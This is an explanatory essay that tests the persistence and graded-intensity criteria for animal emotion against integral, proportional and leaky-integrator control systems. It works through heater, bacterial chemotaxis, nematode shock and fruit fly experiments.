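# Persistence and graded intensity as criteria for emotion, compared with integral and proportional control

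## What the two criteria say and why control systems are a problem for them

Animals cannot report how they feel, so many researchers who study animal emotion look for signs of it in behaviour and bodily responses. Two of these signs are persistence and graded intensity. A response is persistent if it continues after the stimulus that caused it has ended, as when a driver's heart pounds for minutes after a near miss. Its intensity is graded if a stronger, longer or repeated stimulus makes it stronger, as when a near miss on a motorway makes the heart pound harder than a bump in a car park does. Simple reflexes such as the knee jerk appear to have neither property, so researchers use the two to distinguish emotional behaviour from reflexes.

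Ordinary machines can show both persistence and graded intensity. A control system, such as a thermostat or cruise control, measures some quantity, compares it with a target and acts to bring the two together. Some control systems keep a running record of how far off target they have been. They go on acting on that record after the disturbance is over, and they act harder after a larger disturbance. Hardly anyone believes that a heating controller has emotions, so the two criteria either need further conditions or do not define emotion.

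### The 2014 framework

The criteria come from *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014). It treats an emotion as a central state, meaning a state of the nervous system that particular stimuli trigger and that in turn causes behaviour, bodily changes, feelings and changes in thinking. Others disagree about what causes what. William James argued in 1884 that the feeling of fear follows from running away, and many psychologists since have counted the behaviour and the feeling as parts of the emotion rather than effects of it.

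They deliberately set conscious feeling aside. Verbal report is at present the only way to establish what someone feels, so a science that defined emotion by feeling could study only humans. They compare emotion to vision, where researchers have learned a great deal from animals without first explaining what it is like to see. Their approach leaves open whether animals feel anything.

In place of feeling they offer four general properties, the "emotion primitives", which they expect to find across different emotions and different species:

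- Scalability, or graded intensity, means that the state comes in degrees. A person can be annoyed, angry or enraged, and a horse may glance at an odd object or leap away from it.
- Valence means that the state is positive or negative, which shows in opposed behaviours. A dog runs up to its owner and backs away from a firework.
- Persistence means that the state outlasts its stimulus. Blood pressure and stress hormones can stay high for many minutes after a threat has gone.
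- Generalization means that a state set off by one stimulus changes responses to other, unrelated stimuli. Someone who has quarrelled at work snaps at the children in the evening.

Persistence and graded intensity are the two criteria that a control system meets most easily. Valence and generalization raise different problems and need separate tests.

### Reflexes, and what the contrast leaves out

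Anderson and Adolphs present persistence as a key feature that separates emotional behaviour from stimulus-response reflexes. A reflex in this sense depends only on the present stimulus. It has no internal state, meaning a variable inside the system that stores something about past inputs and affects later outputs. Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, write that a reflex has one kind of input and one kind of output and lasts for a fixed, very brief time, so it can be explained without an internal state. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, adds that reflexes are all-or-none, whereas fear can increase from anxiety to panic.

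Some responses called reflexes can persist after the stimulus ends, for a time that varies with the stimulus. The pupil narrows in bright light, a response that *Pupillometry*, a survey of pupil research, also calls the "pupil light reflex". The narrowing can outlast the light. Zele, Feigl and colleagues, in their part of *Standards in Pupillography*, call this sustained constriction a signature of melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment in certain cells of the retina. In humans it can last more than five minutes, depending on the wavelength and strength of the preceding light, according to *Melanopsin Bistability*. A defender of the contrast may reply that the eye is storing something here, so the response is not strictly a reflex. That seems right, but if a pigment can provide storage, then storage is little evidence of emotion. Paul and Mendl (2018) similarly concede in their review *Animal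 emotion* that some persistent changes in animals may be only extended reflex effects.

A room heater shows the difficulty more clearly because everything inside it is known. Its set point is the target temperature, for example 20 °C. If the thermometer reads 17 °C, the difference of 3 degrees is the error. One kind of controller gives more heat the larger the present error is. It stores nothing, and its output falls to zero when the error does. In the terms above, it is a reflex, but a graded one.

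Now give the controller a register in which it adds up the error minute by minute, and let the register decide how hard the heater runs. Somebody opens a window, and the room sits 2 degrees below the set point for ten minutes. The register gains 20 degree-minutes. Had the room been 4 degrees too cold, the gain would have been 40. Then somebody closes the window and the room climbs back to 20 °C. The draught is over and the error is zero, yet the register is still well above its old value, and the heater goes on running harder than it did before the window opened. The extra heat overshoots the target, and only after the room has been too warm for a while do the negative errors bring the register down again. (The equations behind this behaviour, and the variants of it, are a matter for control theory.)

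The register is an internal state of exactly the kind a reflex lacks. A controller with memory is therefore not a reflex, but memory alone does not make it emotional, so it fits neither side of the contrast between reflex and emotion. The sceptic Anderson and Adolphs have in mind holds that insects are complicated little robots, sets of reflexes connected by feedback loops. A lasting internal state is good evidence against that view, but much weaker evidence against the view that insects are controllers with memory.

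There are similar cases in animals. The larval zebrafish hunts single-celled prey in a coordinated and persistent way, but Adolphs denies that this is an emotion because the circuits that trigger it are too rigid and too closely tied to particular visual cues. Birds' courtship displays also involve persistent states, and he places them somewhere between reflexes and emotions, partly because they tend to be all-or-none. He calls for finer distinctions among these intermediate control states.

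### The triviality objection

The worry about heaters can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A heating controller that adds up its error has an internal state that persists after its stimulus has ended and that grows with its stimulus.
2. A heating controller has no emotions.
3. If a criterion is sufficient for emotion, then everything that meets the criterion has an emotion.

Conclusion: persistence and graded intensity are not together sufficient for emotion.

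The argument is valid, and its third premise only states what "sufficient" means. Calculation and measurement can settle whether the first premise is right about how controllers behave. A determined functionalist, who holds that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, might still reject the second premise. If emotion is whatever meets the criteria, then the heater has a very small emotion, and our surprise at this is not an argument against it.

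Paul and Mendl's distinction between descriptive and prescriptive definitions helps to show the drawback of that answer. A descriptive definition records how people use a word, and it would exclude the heater, if only because people treat conscious feeling as central to emotion. A prescriptive definition is a researcher's decision about which events a theory is to explain, so it can be useless but not false. If "emotion" covers heating controllers, then saying that fruit flies have emotions means little more than that they have some memory of recent stimuli, which was not in much doubt. The people who look for emotion in flies want to learn about the origins of fear and anger, and a definition that includes the heater is too broad for that purpose.

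The objection has less force if a species must show all four of Anderson and Adolphs's properties to count as having a capacity for emotion, which is how Paul and Mendl read the framework. But Anderson and Adolphs suggest starting with a search for behaviours that show "some or all of the core properties", and in practice researchers often have data on only some. In a later article for the Simons Foundation, they discuss flies that respond to an overhead shadow. Scientists had measured graded intensity, persistence and generalization in these flies, and Anderson and Adolphs think these properties justify calling the internal state an emotion primitive because they distinguish it from a simple reflex. Generalization may well justify the term, but differing from a simple reflex is not enough, since a heater's register does too.

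### The authors' own remarks

Two passages in the 2014 article bear on the objection, although neither has heating controllers in view.

Neurons that track a threat may do so by accumulating sensory input over time. A circuit that accumulates has to hold its total somewhere, so its activity may continue after the input has stopped. Anderson and Adolphs conclude that persistence "could be a natural consequence" of the neural mechanisms that underlie scalability. This is a sensible point about brains, and it strengthens the objection, because the heater's register is also an accumulator that holds its total. It also means that persistence and scalability may not be two separate findings. Fruit flies that receive repeated air puffs stay active afterwards, and Paul and Mendl report that the activity lasts longer when the puffs are stronger or more numerous. A single accumulator with a slow leak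 would produce that whole pattern.

The other passage concerns robots. A robot, like an actor, can reproduce the outward signs of emotion, and Anderson and Adolphs answer that if robots lack central emotion states, then "by definition" they lack emotions. This is a reasonable reply to cases of mimicry, since a smile painted on a machine has no state behind it. Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions*, an article on emotion in robots, likewise distinguish emotional expression for communication from emotion as a mechanism that organises behaviour.

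The reply does beg the question when applied to the heater. The heater has a state inside it that causes its output, so it isn't mimicking anything. The dispute is over whether that state is an emotional one. The definition could settle this only if one of the words in "central emotion state" excluded the heater. "Central" refers to the central nervous system, which the heater lacks. But Anderson and Adolphs allow that engineers may someday build approximations to such states in computers, and Adolphs and Andler hold that robots with very different hardware could in principle have emotions, so a missing nervous system cannot be decisive. Only the word "emotion" could then exclude the heater, and the four properties were supposed to be the test for when that word applies.

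The 2014 article does contain an independent test for central states, illustrated by the fruit fly's body clock. Mutations in the clock's core change many daily rhythms together, while a change to one output doesn't affect the others. Anderson and Adolphs regard this parallel effect on many outputs as a defining feature of a central state. But a body clock is not an emotion, and a heater would also pass the test if its register controlled a fan, a boiler and a warning lamp at once. The test identifies states that govern several outputs, so another condition is needed to identify which of those states are emotional.

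### Sufficient, necessary, or evidence

How much damage the objection does depends on what persistence and graded intensity are supposed to be.

If persistence and graded intensity are supposed to be sufficient for emotion, one clear counterexample refutes the claim, and the heater seems to be one. Probably no one thinks these two criteria alone are sufficient. Adolphs does not, given what he writes about zebrafish.

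If the two criteria are only necessary conditions for emotion, the heater is no objection to them, just as cats are no objection to the claim that a horse must have a heart. An emotion that lacked one of the criteria would count against this reading. Adolphs and Andler allow for such cases, since they expect an instance of emotion to show most but not all of the features on their list. But such cases are hard to establish because, as Paul and Mendl point out, failing to find a property in a species does not prove that the property is absent. For example, an experimenter who saw no persistence may have stopped watching too soon.

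On the evidential reading, the marks raise or lower the probability that a state is emotional. *Bridging the Gap*, an article on human and animal emotions, treats the primitives this way, as properties of indicators that can serve as markers of animal emotion. The evidential reading also fits best with what Adolphs and Andler wrote in 2018. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino objected in a comment on their paper that their list of features looked like everyday platitudes about emotion. They replied that the list was a preliminary starting point and that their functionalism was a method of investigation, not a definition, largely because it was too early for definitions.

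Evidence can be strong or weak, and here the heater matters again. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a state is emotional, once we know that it shows both marks, are

odds before × P(both marks if emotional) / P(both marks if not emotional).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of emotional states show both marks and that the odds of emotion before testing are even. If the only rivals are reflexes, and 3% of those show both marks, the likelihood ratio is 30 and the probability of emotion rises to about 97%. If the rivals also include controllers with memory, and 60% of all the rivals show both marks, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the probability is 60%. The measurements are the same in both cases, but the second includes a wider range of non-emotional systems that could have produced them. If a single accumulator tends to produce both marks together, the ratios for persistence and graded intensity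 cannot be multiplied as though the marks were independent.

The evidential reading is the most defensible of the three, and it turns a dispute about definitions into a practical question: which further observations would be common among emotional states and rare among controllers? The answer may not be a sharp boundary. Adolphs suspects that the point at which we classify a state as a true emotion may be "more a matter of convention than scientific discovery". Even a convention needs reasons, though, and a judge faced with a doubtful animal or machine can look for them in this order:

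1. Say which state is in question and which stimulus is supposed to cause it.
2. Measure whether the response continues after that stimulus has ended, and whether it grows with the strength, length or repetition of the stimulus.
3. Fit the simplest controller that could produce the same measurements. If a reflex with no memory is enough, the case for emotion has little to stand on.
4. If a controller with memory fits, add one further condition at a time, beginning with valence and generalization and going on to what the state responds to and for whose sake.
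5. Check each condition in both directions. It should exclude the heater and keep the states that nearly everyone accepts as emotions, such as a mouse's fear of a predator.
6. Apply whatever conditions survive to the doubtful case.

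## What simple controllers do when a stimulus ends

The heater with a register appeared to meet both criteria. Calculation can confirm this, and it can also show which part of a controller produces which property. Engineers build most controllers from three terms. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on the sum of past errors, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing, which gives a crude forecast of the next error. A controller with all three is a PID controller, and Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook, write its output u as

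u = kp × e + ki × ∫e dt + kd × de/dt

where e is the error and the gains kp, ki and kd are constants that fix how much each term contributes.

Such controllers are very common. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand industrial controllers, in which 97% of the regulatory ones used PID feedback. In another survey they cite, of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in the Chinese province of Guangdong, 94.4% of the controllers had proportional and integral terms, and another 3.7% also had a derivative term. Nearly all the controllers in the Guangdong survey therefore kept a running sum of past errors. If that sum is enough for persistence and graded intensity, both properties are common in industrial equipment.

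### One stimulus through each device

Suppose that a stimulus s jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for 10 seconds and drops back to 0. On a second occasion it jumps to 2, again for 10 seconds. Each controller receives s as its input in place of the error. Assume for now that the output does not affect the stimulus, as when an experimenter plays a tone that an animal cannot turn off.

A proportional controller computes u = kp × s, so its response is graded but does not persist after the stimulus. With a gain of 2, the output is 2 during the weak stimulus and 4 during the strong one, and it falls to 0 as soon as the stimulus stops.

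An integral controller computes a running total, u = ki × ∫s dt, or equivalently du/dt = ki × s. Its output rises while there is a stimulus and stops changing when there is none. With a gain of 0.1 per second, the weak stimulus brings the output to 0.1 × 1 × 10 = 1 and the strong one brings it to 2, and the output then stays at that level indefinitely. A weak stimulus that lasts 20 seconds also brings it to 2, so you can't tell from the total alone whether a stimulus was long and weak or short and strong.

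Few real stores hold their contents for ever. A leaky integrator is a store that drains, and its equation is

τ × dx/dt = −x + s

where x is the amount in store and τ is the time constant. The term −x is the leak, and it makes a fuller store drain faster. Take a time constant of 20 seconds. During the stimulus x climbs towards s, and after 10 seconds it has reached s × (1 − e^(−10/20)), which is 0.39 for the weak stimulus and 0.79 for the strong one. After the stimulus x decays, falling to about 37% of its value every 20 seconds.

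An exponential decay never strictly ends, so an observer needs a threshold below which the response counts as over, perhaps because an animal's movements have become too slight to detect. Call the threshold θ. The response crosses it when peak × e^(−t/τ) = θ, and solving for t gives

t = τ × ln(peak / θ)

With a threshold of 0.1, the response lasts a further 27 seconds after the weak stimulus and 41 seconds after the strong one. Doubling the peak adds ln 2 to ln(peak / θ), so each doubling lengthens the response by τ × ln 2, here about 14 seconds. The duration therefore grows slowly with the strength of the stimulus. A stimulus eight times as strong as the weak one is three doublings up and gives 69 seconds. The added time does not depend on the threshold, so an experimenter can calculate the time constant from the difference between two durations without knowing the threshold.

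Longer and repeated stimuli have the same kind of effect. A weak 20-second stimulus fills the store to 0.63, which keeps it above the threshold for 37 seconds afterwards. Two weak 10-second stimuli with a 10-second pause between them fill it to 0.54, which keeps it above the threshold for 34 seconds. Each further repetition adds less, and at this spacing the peak never rises above about 0.62. A single stored number can therefore produce a response that grows with the strength, length and repetition of the stimulus and outlasts it. The flies in the air-puff experiments show the same broad pattern.

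Pure integrators can become leaky, and vice versa. If engineers use the concentration of a molecule as the integral, any decay of the molecule adds a leak to the equation, and the result is what *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming* (2026) calls "quasi-integral control". *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes a way to remove the leak. If the enzymes that destroy the molecule are already working at full capacity, they remove it at a constant rate however much of it there is.

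Feeding a fraction w of a leaky store's content back into its input can make the store nearly perfect. The equation becomes τ × dx/dt = −(1 − w)x + s, and the effective time constant becomes τ / (1 − w). With w = 0.9 it rises from 20 seconds to 200, and with w = 1 the leak vanishes. Åström and Murray describe an early form of integral control, "automatic reset", that worked this way because a leaky element was much easier to build than a true integrator. A network of neurons can do something similar, forming a line attractor, a pattern of activity that can rest at any of a continuous range of levels.

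A switch with hysteresis behaves differently from all of these. Suppose its output goes to 1 when its input rises above 0.8, returns to 0 only when the input falls below −0.2, and otherwise stays as it was. Stimuli of strength 1 and 2 both turn it on, with the same output of 1. When the stimulus drops to 0, the switch stays on until it receives a negative signal strong enough to turn it off. A stimulus of 0.5 doesn't turn it on, however long it lasts. Many household thermostats work this way. If the heating comes on at 19 °C and goes off at 21 °C, you can't tell from a reading of 20 °C whether it is on. Several switches together can give a graded result. If a second switch turns on above 1.6 and also stays on at 0, the total output after the stimulus ends is 1 for the weak stimulus and 2 for the strong one.

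The derivative term, u = kd × ds/dt, responds only while the stimulus is changing. If the weak stimulus takes half a second to rise, a derivative gain of 1 second gives an output of 2 during the rise, 0 while the stimulus is constant, and −2 during the half second in which it falls. The strong stimulus gives 4 and −4. These outputs end when the stimulus does, but the output of a practical derivative term can persist. As Åström and Murray show, engineers can approximate a derivative by subtracting a smoothed copy of the signal from the signal, and the smoothed copy is a leaky integrator. With the 20-second store from above, the output for the weak stimulus starts at 1, falls to 0.61, drops to −0.39 when the stimulus stops and then fades. An engineer would normally choose a much shorter time constant. The rebound outlasts the stimulus and is larger for a stronger stimulus, but has the opposite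 sign to the initial response.

With the gains above, a controller that adds the proportional and integral terms has an output of 3 or 6 just before the stimulus stops. The output then drops to 1 or 2 and stays there. The stored total drives only this one output. When it also alters the gains of other control loops, as in gain scheduling, the question is about generalization.

Proportional control is thus graded without persisting, and hysteresis persists without being graded, so neither criterion implies the other. Even so, one first-order equation, which specifies how fast a single variable changes, is enough to produce both:

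| Device | Rule | Output at the end of the stimulus (strength 1; 2) | Output afterwards | Graded? | Persistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | u = 2s | 2; 4 | 0 at once | Yes | No |
| Derivative | u = ds/dt | 0; 0 | Brief spike of opposite sign, then 0 | Only while the stimulus changes | No |
| Hysteresis | On above 0.8, off below −0.2 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 until an opposite signal arrives | No | Yes |
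| Pure integral | du/dt = 0.1s | 1; 2 | 1; 2 indefinitely | Yes | Yes |
| Leaky integrator | 20 × dx/dt = −x + s | 0.39; 0.79 | Above 0.1 for 27 s; 41 s | Yes | Yes |

### Closing the loop

In a working controller, the output changes the error. A heater warms the room, which shrinks the error and so changes the heater's output. This closed loop explains why engineers want an integral term.

A room at 20 °C on a cold day needs constant heat. A purely proportional controller gives heat only when there is an error, so the room settles a little below the target. In a simulation by Åström and Murray, proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 left 50%, 33% and 17% of a change in the set point uncorrected. Adding an integral term removes this shortfall. If the output and the error had both settled while the error was not zero, the sum of errors would keep changing, and the output would change with it, which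 contradicts its having settled. The error must therefore be zero. The integral term then keeps supplying the heat the room needs, and engineers add it to get this persistent output at zero error.

Suppose a heater's integral controller has a gain of 0.5 per °C·hour, and an output of 1 means full power. Starting from zero, the integral term rises to 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, or half power, when the room is 2 °C too cold for 30 minutes. If the error then goes to zero, the extra half power continues. If the room instead sits 1 °C above the target, the term falls by 0.5 per hour and takes an hour to return to zero. After 30 minutes at 4 °C too cold, the term reaches full power and takes two hours to return to zero at 1 °C above the target, so the response is twice as strong and lasts twice as long. A smaller gain would weaken the response without shortening it, because each degree-hour of cold takes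 one degree-hour of excess warmth to cancel at any gain.

After somebody closed the window, the room needed the same heat as before, so the integral term had to return to its old value, which required the heater to overshoot. A lasting change in heating demand keeps the term at a new value. If winter sets in and the room needs another quarter of full power, the term has to stay 0.25 higher until spring.

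A leak would bring the extra heat down without overshoot, but it would make the heater less accurate. With a leak, the equation becomes du/dt = ki × e − u/τ, and the error settles at e = u / (ki × τ) instead of zero. If the heater must run at half power and the leak has a time constant of 10 hours, the room stays 0.1 °C too cold.

In *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat*, Haidekker (2014) describes a controller he designed for a house. In each 30-minute cycle, the furnace burns for a base time, for example 8 minutes, plus 20 to 25% of the cycle for every degree the room is below the target. At the end of the cycle, the program adds a small multiple of the remaining error to the base time. If the room keeps ending its cycles slightly too cold, the base time gradually rises, and it stays at its new value once the room reaches the target. The base time is the integral register, and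 it is the only number the software needs to store.

### Integrator windup

A heater controller's integral term can keep growing after the heater reaches full power. Suppose that a room stays 4 °C too cold for an hour and the integral term reaches 2, twice the value that produces full power. If the room later sits 1 °C too warm, the term takes two hours to fall to 1, and the heater runs at full power the whole time. (In reality the room would get even hotter, and the larger error would shorten the delay.) Engineers call this integrator windup and treat it as a fault.

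Åström and Murray illustrate windup with a simulation of cruise control. A car with a target speed of 20 m/s reaches a 6° slope at 5 seconds. The slope is so steep that the car regains speed only slowly even at full throttle. The error stays positive and the integral term keeps growing until the car returns to its target speed at 25 seconds. By then the controller's output is well beyond what the throttle can deliver, so the throttle stays wide open and the car overshoots. It settles at the target only at about 40 seconds. The usual fix is an extra feedback path that reduces the integral term according to the difference between the controller's output and what the throttle can deliver. The output then stays close to the throttle's limit and starts to fall as soon as the error changes sign.

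Windup is a purer case of persistence than normal integral action, because the response continues after its cause has gone and serves no purpose. Engineers call it a fault, but that doesn't matter to the two criteria, which describe only how a response behaves. Windup also shows that a response can be graded in duration instead of strength. An hour at 4 °C too cold produces no more power than half an hour does, because the heater is already at its limit, but the full power lasts much longer. An observer who recorded only the strength of the response would miss this difference.

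### When the stored state lasts and the response fades

In the heater the register and the output rise and fall together, but in other systems one can change without the other. The standard example is the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims in straight runs interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, the bacterium tumbles less and so keeps swimming toward higher concentrations. If the concentration then stays high, tumbling returns to its earlier rate. *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) reports that this recovery takes a few minutes. Biologists call an exact return perfect adaptation.

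The recovery depends on methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors that detect the attractant. One enzyme adds methyl groups, and another removes them faster when the receptors are more active. An attractant lowers receptor activity, so methyl groups accumulate and raise it again. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) describes this system as a molecular memory that compares past inputs with present ones.

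Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler had found that the return stays precise even when the amounts and reaction rates of the proteins change dramatically. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) used control theory to explain why in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*. They showed that Barkai and Leibler's model of the pathway contains an integral controller, and argued that any robust mechanism for perfect adaptation must include integral control in some form. The reason is the same as for the heater. If the methylation level changes whenever activity differs from its set point, and for no other reason, it can settle only when activity is back at the set point.

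A simplified version of the model that Ito and Sagawa (2015), in *Maxwell's demon in biochemical signal transduction with feedback loop*, use makes the separation visible. Let a be the receptor's activity relative to its normal level, m the methylation level relative to its starting value, and l the added attractant. In suitable units,

a = m − l and dm/dt = −a / τ

With τ still at 20 seconds, adding a constant attractant of strength 1 drops activity to −1 at once. Activity then recovers to −0.37 after 20 seconds and −0.01 after 100, while m rises to almost 1 and stays there. With strength 2, activity starts at −2 and recovers just as completely, but m ends up near 2. A researcher who watched only the tumbling would see the response vanish under a constant stimulus, although the bacterium now contains a graded record of the concentration.

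When the attractant is removed, activity jumps to +1 or +2 because m is still adjusted to the old concentration, then fades as m falls. The stored state outlasts the stimulus, but the response it produces is the reverse of the original one, with extra tumbling instead of longer runs. The filtered derivative rebounded for the same reason, since substituting m − l into the second equation gives τ × dm/dt = −m + l, the leaky integrator again.

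Real bacteria depart from the simplified model. In *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli*, Clausznitzer, Oleksiuk and colleagues (2010) used an optical method to follow signalling inside cells while they added and removed a chemical relative of aspartate. Larger steps gave larger initial responses, as expected. But adaptation was imperfect, because activity stayed below its earlier level after large additions. Recovery was also much faster after removal than after addition, so the trace of a past attractant disappears quickly.

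According to *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, activity depends approximately on u × e^(−γm) over a wide range of concentrations, where u is the concentration, m the stored state and γ a constant. Full adaptation returns this product to its old value, so each doubling of the concentration raises m by ln 2 / γ. A step from 1 to 2 then produces the same response as a step from 2 to 4. The stored state therefore grows with the concentration itself, while the visible response grows only with the relative change. Calm behaviour in an animal under constant threat is likewise poor evidence that its internal state has gone, since habituation could hide that state in much the same way.

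### A stone in the sun

A stone left in the sun stays warm after the sun has gone. Let x be its temperature above that of the air, and s the excess it would eventually reach at the current level of sunshine. The stone warms and cools approximately according to τ × dx/dt = −x + s, which is the leaky integrator again. Suppose the time constant is one hour, and the stone would eventually reach 10 °C above the air in weak sun and 20 °C in strong sun. After two hours of sun, it is 8.6 °C or 17.3 °C warmer than the air. If it feels warm as long as the excess is above 2 °C, it will feel warm for another 1 hour 28 minutes after weak sun and 2 hours 9 minutes after strong sun. The difference of about 42 minutes is the time constant multiplied by ln 2.

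Many other things behave like the stone. Åström and Murray note that a first-order equation is enough whenever one variable captures the storage of mass, momentum or energy, with examples including the speed of a car and the level of water in a tank. A car that keeps rolling after the driver releases the accelerator therefore meets both criteria.

The stone regulates nothing and has no set point or error, so the triviality objection doesn't depend on anything special about control. A defender of the criteria can answer that Anderson and Adolphs require a state that causes behaviour, and that a stone's warmth causes none. That seems a fair reply, but it excludes only the stone and not the heater, because the heater's register does cause what the heater does.

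A proportional controller's response can also outlast the stimulus, because a room stores heat, as the stone does. Suppose that a room loses its warmth with a time constant of 5 hours, and that its heater at full power would eventually warm it by 25 °C. The heater supplies a constant amount of heat to suit the weather, and a proportional controller with Haidekker's gain adds 0.2 of full power for each degree the room cools. This feedback shortens the room's time constant to 5 / (1 + 0.2 × 25) hours, or 50 minutes. If an open window cools the room by 1 °C, the extra heat is at 20% of full power when the window closes and takes 69 minutes to fall below 5%. If the room has cooled by 2 °C, the extra heat starts at 40% and takes 104 minutes.

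This proportional controller has no memory, yet it goes on responding for more than an hour after the window closes, and for longer after a bigger draught. Whether that counts as persistence depends on what counts as the stimulus. The response outlasts the open window, but it fades together with the error at the thermometer, so if the error is the stimulus, the controller is only a graded reflex. An experimenter who times an animal's response faces the same choice, since a smell can linger in the cage after the experimenter removes its source.

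## How to test whether a response outlasts its stimulus and grows with it

Like the proportional heater, an animal can keep responding after an event without any lasting state in its brain. An experimenter therefore has to confirm that the stimulus is over, find out what keeps the response going, and only then measure how the response varies with the stimulus.

### Making sure that the stimulus has ended

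Persistence is easiest to test with a short stimulus that stops abruptly. In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) shocked *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny nematode worm with 302 neurons. They put four worms on a small strip of bacteria, their food, on an agar plate between two copper electrodes 6 cm apart, passed an alternating current through the agar and filmed the worms. The worms normally crawled at about 0.1 mm per second, and a shock raised this to 0.2 or 0.3. After a 5-second shock at 30 volts, they stayed faster than normal for a minute and a half.

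In *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, a protocol from the same laboratory, Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues (2026) explain that a brief shock makes it easier to tell whether the worm or the stimulus is sustaining the behaviour. In older tests, such as those where worms follow a chemical or temperature gradient, the stimulus usually continues throughout the behaviour. Their protocol also has the experimenter record the voltage and current during each run, which shows exactly when the shock stopped.

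Other stimuli have no such clear end. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026) put single flies into circular arenas 1 cm across for ten minutes. They measured how far the flies walked and how close they kept to the wall, which researchers often interpret as a sign of anxiety in mice and rats. Before the test, the experimenters had starved some flies, isolated others, deprived others of sleep or mates, or tapped the arena sharply on a table. Most of these treatments made the flies keep closer to the wall, walk more, or both. Because most treatments came before the test, Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues consider the results consistent with a short-term persistent state.

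How well this inference works depends on the treatment. The tapping was over when the test began, and the flies still followed the wall more and walked more. Both effects had gone when the experimenters tested flies again after 30 minutes. This is good evidence of a response that lasts for minutes. A starved fly, on the other hand, is still hungry during the test, and an isolated fly is still alone. Heat is no evidence of persistence at all, because the heat plate was on during the test. (The paper's discussion names electric shock as the exception to the rule that treatments came first, but according to the methods the experimenters gave the shocks before the test.)

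For starvation and isolation, the better evidence comes from a later test, a day after the flies got their food or companions back. Their wall-following had moved towards its original level but had not fully reached it. The deprivation had ended by then, although a fly may need more than a day to make up for two days without food.

### Finding where the memory sits

When a response outlasts its stimulus, some trace of the stimulus must remain in the surroundings, the body, the sense organs, the motor system or the brain. Only a trace in the brain would be a central state in Anderson and Adolphs's sense. The worm experiment includes checks on most of these possible locations.

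A stimulus can move an animal into different surroundings, which may then prolong its response. Worms crawl faster off food than on it, so a shock that drove them off the small food patch could have raised their speed for as long as they stayed away. Tee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on plates with bacteria all over the area between the electrodes, and speed rose and fell in much the same way. A more general check is to put an untreated animal into the arena as soon as the treated one has left. If the untreated animal responds too, the arena holds a trace of the stimulus.

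A response may also outlast its stimulus because the body is still changed. For example, an electric current heats agar, and a warm worm might crawl faster. But the agar had not warmed measurably after 5 seconds at 30 volts, although it was 1.6 °C warmer after a minute. Mutant worms without a channel needed to sense temperature also responded normally. In larger animals, lasting bodily changes include wet feathers, an injury, an empty stomach and hormones in the blood. If an animal's heart beats fast because adrenaline is still circulating, at least part of the memory is in its blood. The experimenter can test for this by producing the bodily change without the stimulus, for example by injecting adrenaline, or by reversing the change once the stimulus is over.

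A sense organ can go on signalling after its input has stopped, as the pigment in the eye does after bright light. An experimenter can check for this by recording from the sensory neurons, or by silencing them when the stimulus ends and seeing whether the response stops too. Tee and colleagues could not do either because they had not identified the neurons that detect the shock. They found that the response depends on particular calcium channels, but these occur in most of the worm's neurons. Their results are therefore compatible with a sensory neuron that keeps firing for a minute or more.

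Movement may continue without the underlying state, or tired muscles may hide a state that is still there. To test whether the shock acted directly on the muscles, Tee and colleagues reduced one of the calcium channels in neurons only, which suppressed the response. Restoring the channel only in the muscles of mutant worms did not bring the response back. To check for fatigue, they also shocked worms continuously for ten minutes at 30 volts. The worms' speed stayed high for only 5.5 minutes, but five 30-second shocks with 90-second pauses kept it high for much longer. The worms kept running through much of each pause, so tired muscles are an unlikely explanation for the slowdown.

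Ruling out the other places leaves the brain, but this is weak evidence if the list is incomplete. The evidence is stronger if changing the signalling between neurons changes how long the response lasts. Tee and colleagues tested worms with mutations in a gene needed to make neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals. These worms stayed fast for much longer than normal worms after shocks at either voltage, although they responded more weakly during the 30-volt shock. Neuropeptides therefore seem to help end the state. The Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering emotion in the brain* (2018) describes a search for a neural state that lasts as long as an animal's freezing when something looms overhead.

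In the preprint *Deconstructing a behavioral state*, Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues (2026) found such states directly in the same species. They imaged activity across the worm's brain and identified neurons that add up unpleasant stimuli, some over seconds and others over minutes. Interfering with these neurons changed the lasting behaviour. The neurons work in parallel, and different ones control different parts of the behaviour, such as speed and readiness to respond to the next unpleasant stimulus. The memory is therefore in the brain, but a single leaky integrator would be too simple a description of it.

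### How long is long enough

A startle at a loud bang is over in about a second, and surprise usually passes within seconds. Paul and Mendl write that sadness and anxiety in humans can last for weeks or months. No minimum duration suits all of these. A one-minute minimum would exclude startle and surprise, but requiring only that a response continue after the stimulus would include many extended reflexes.

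The duration of a response is more useful when compared with the length of the stimulus and with the time that traces outside the brain take to disappear. The worms ran for 90 seconds after a 5-second shock, 18 times as long as the shock lasted, which is hard to explain as the shock's immediate effect. But if adrenaline takes five minutes to clear from an animal's blood, a fast heartbeat that lasts two minutes is little evidence of a central state, however short the stimulus was.

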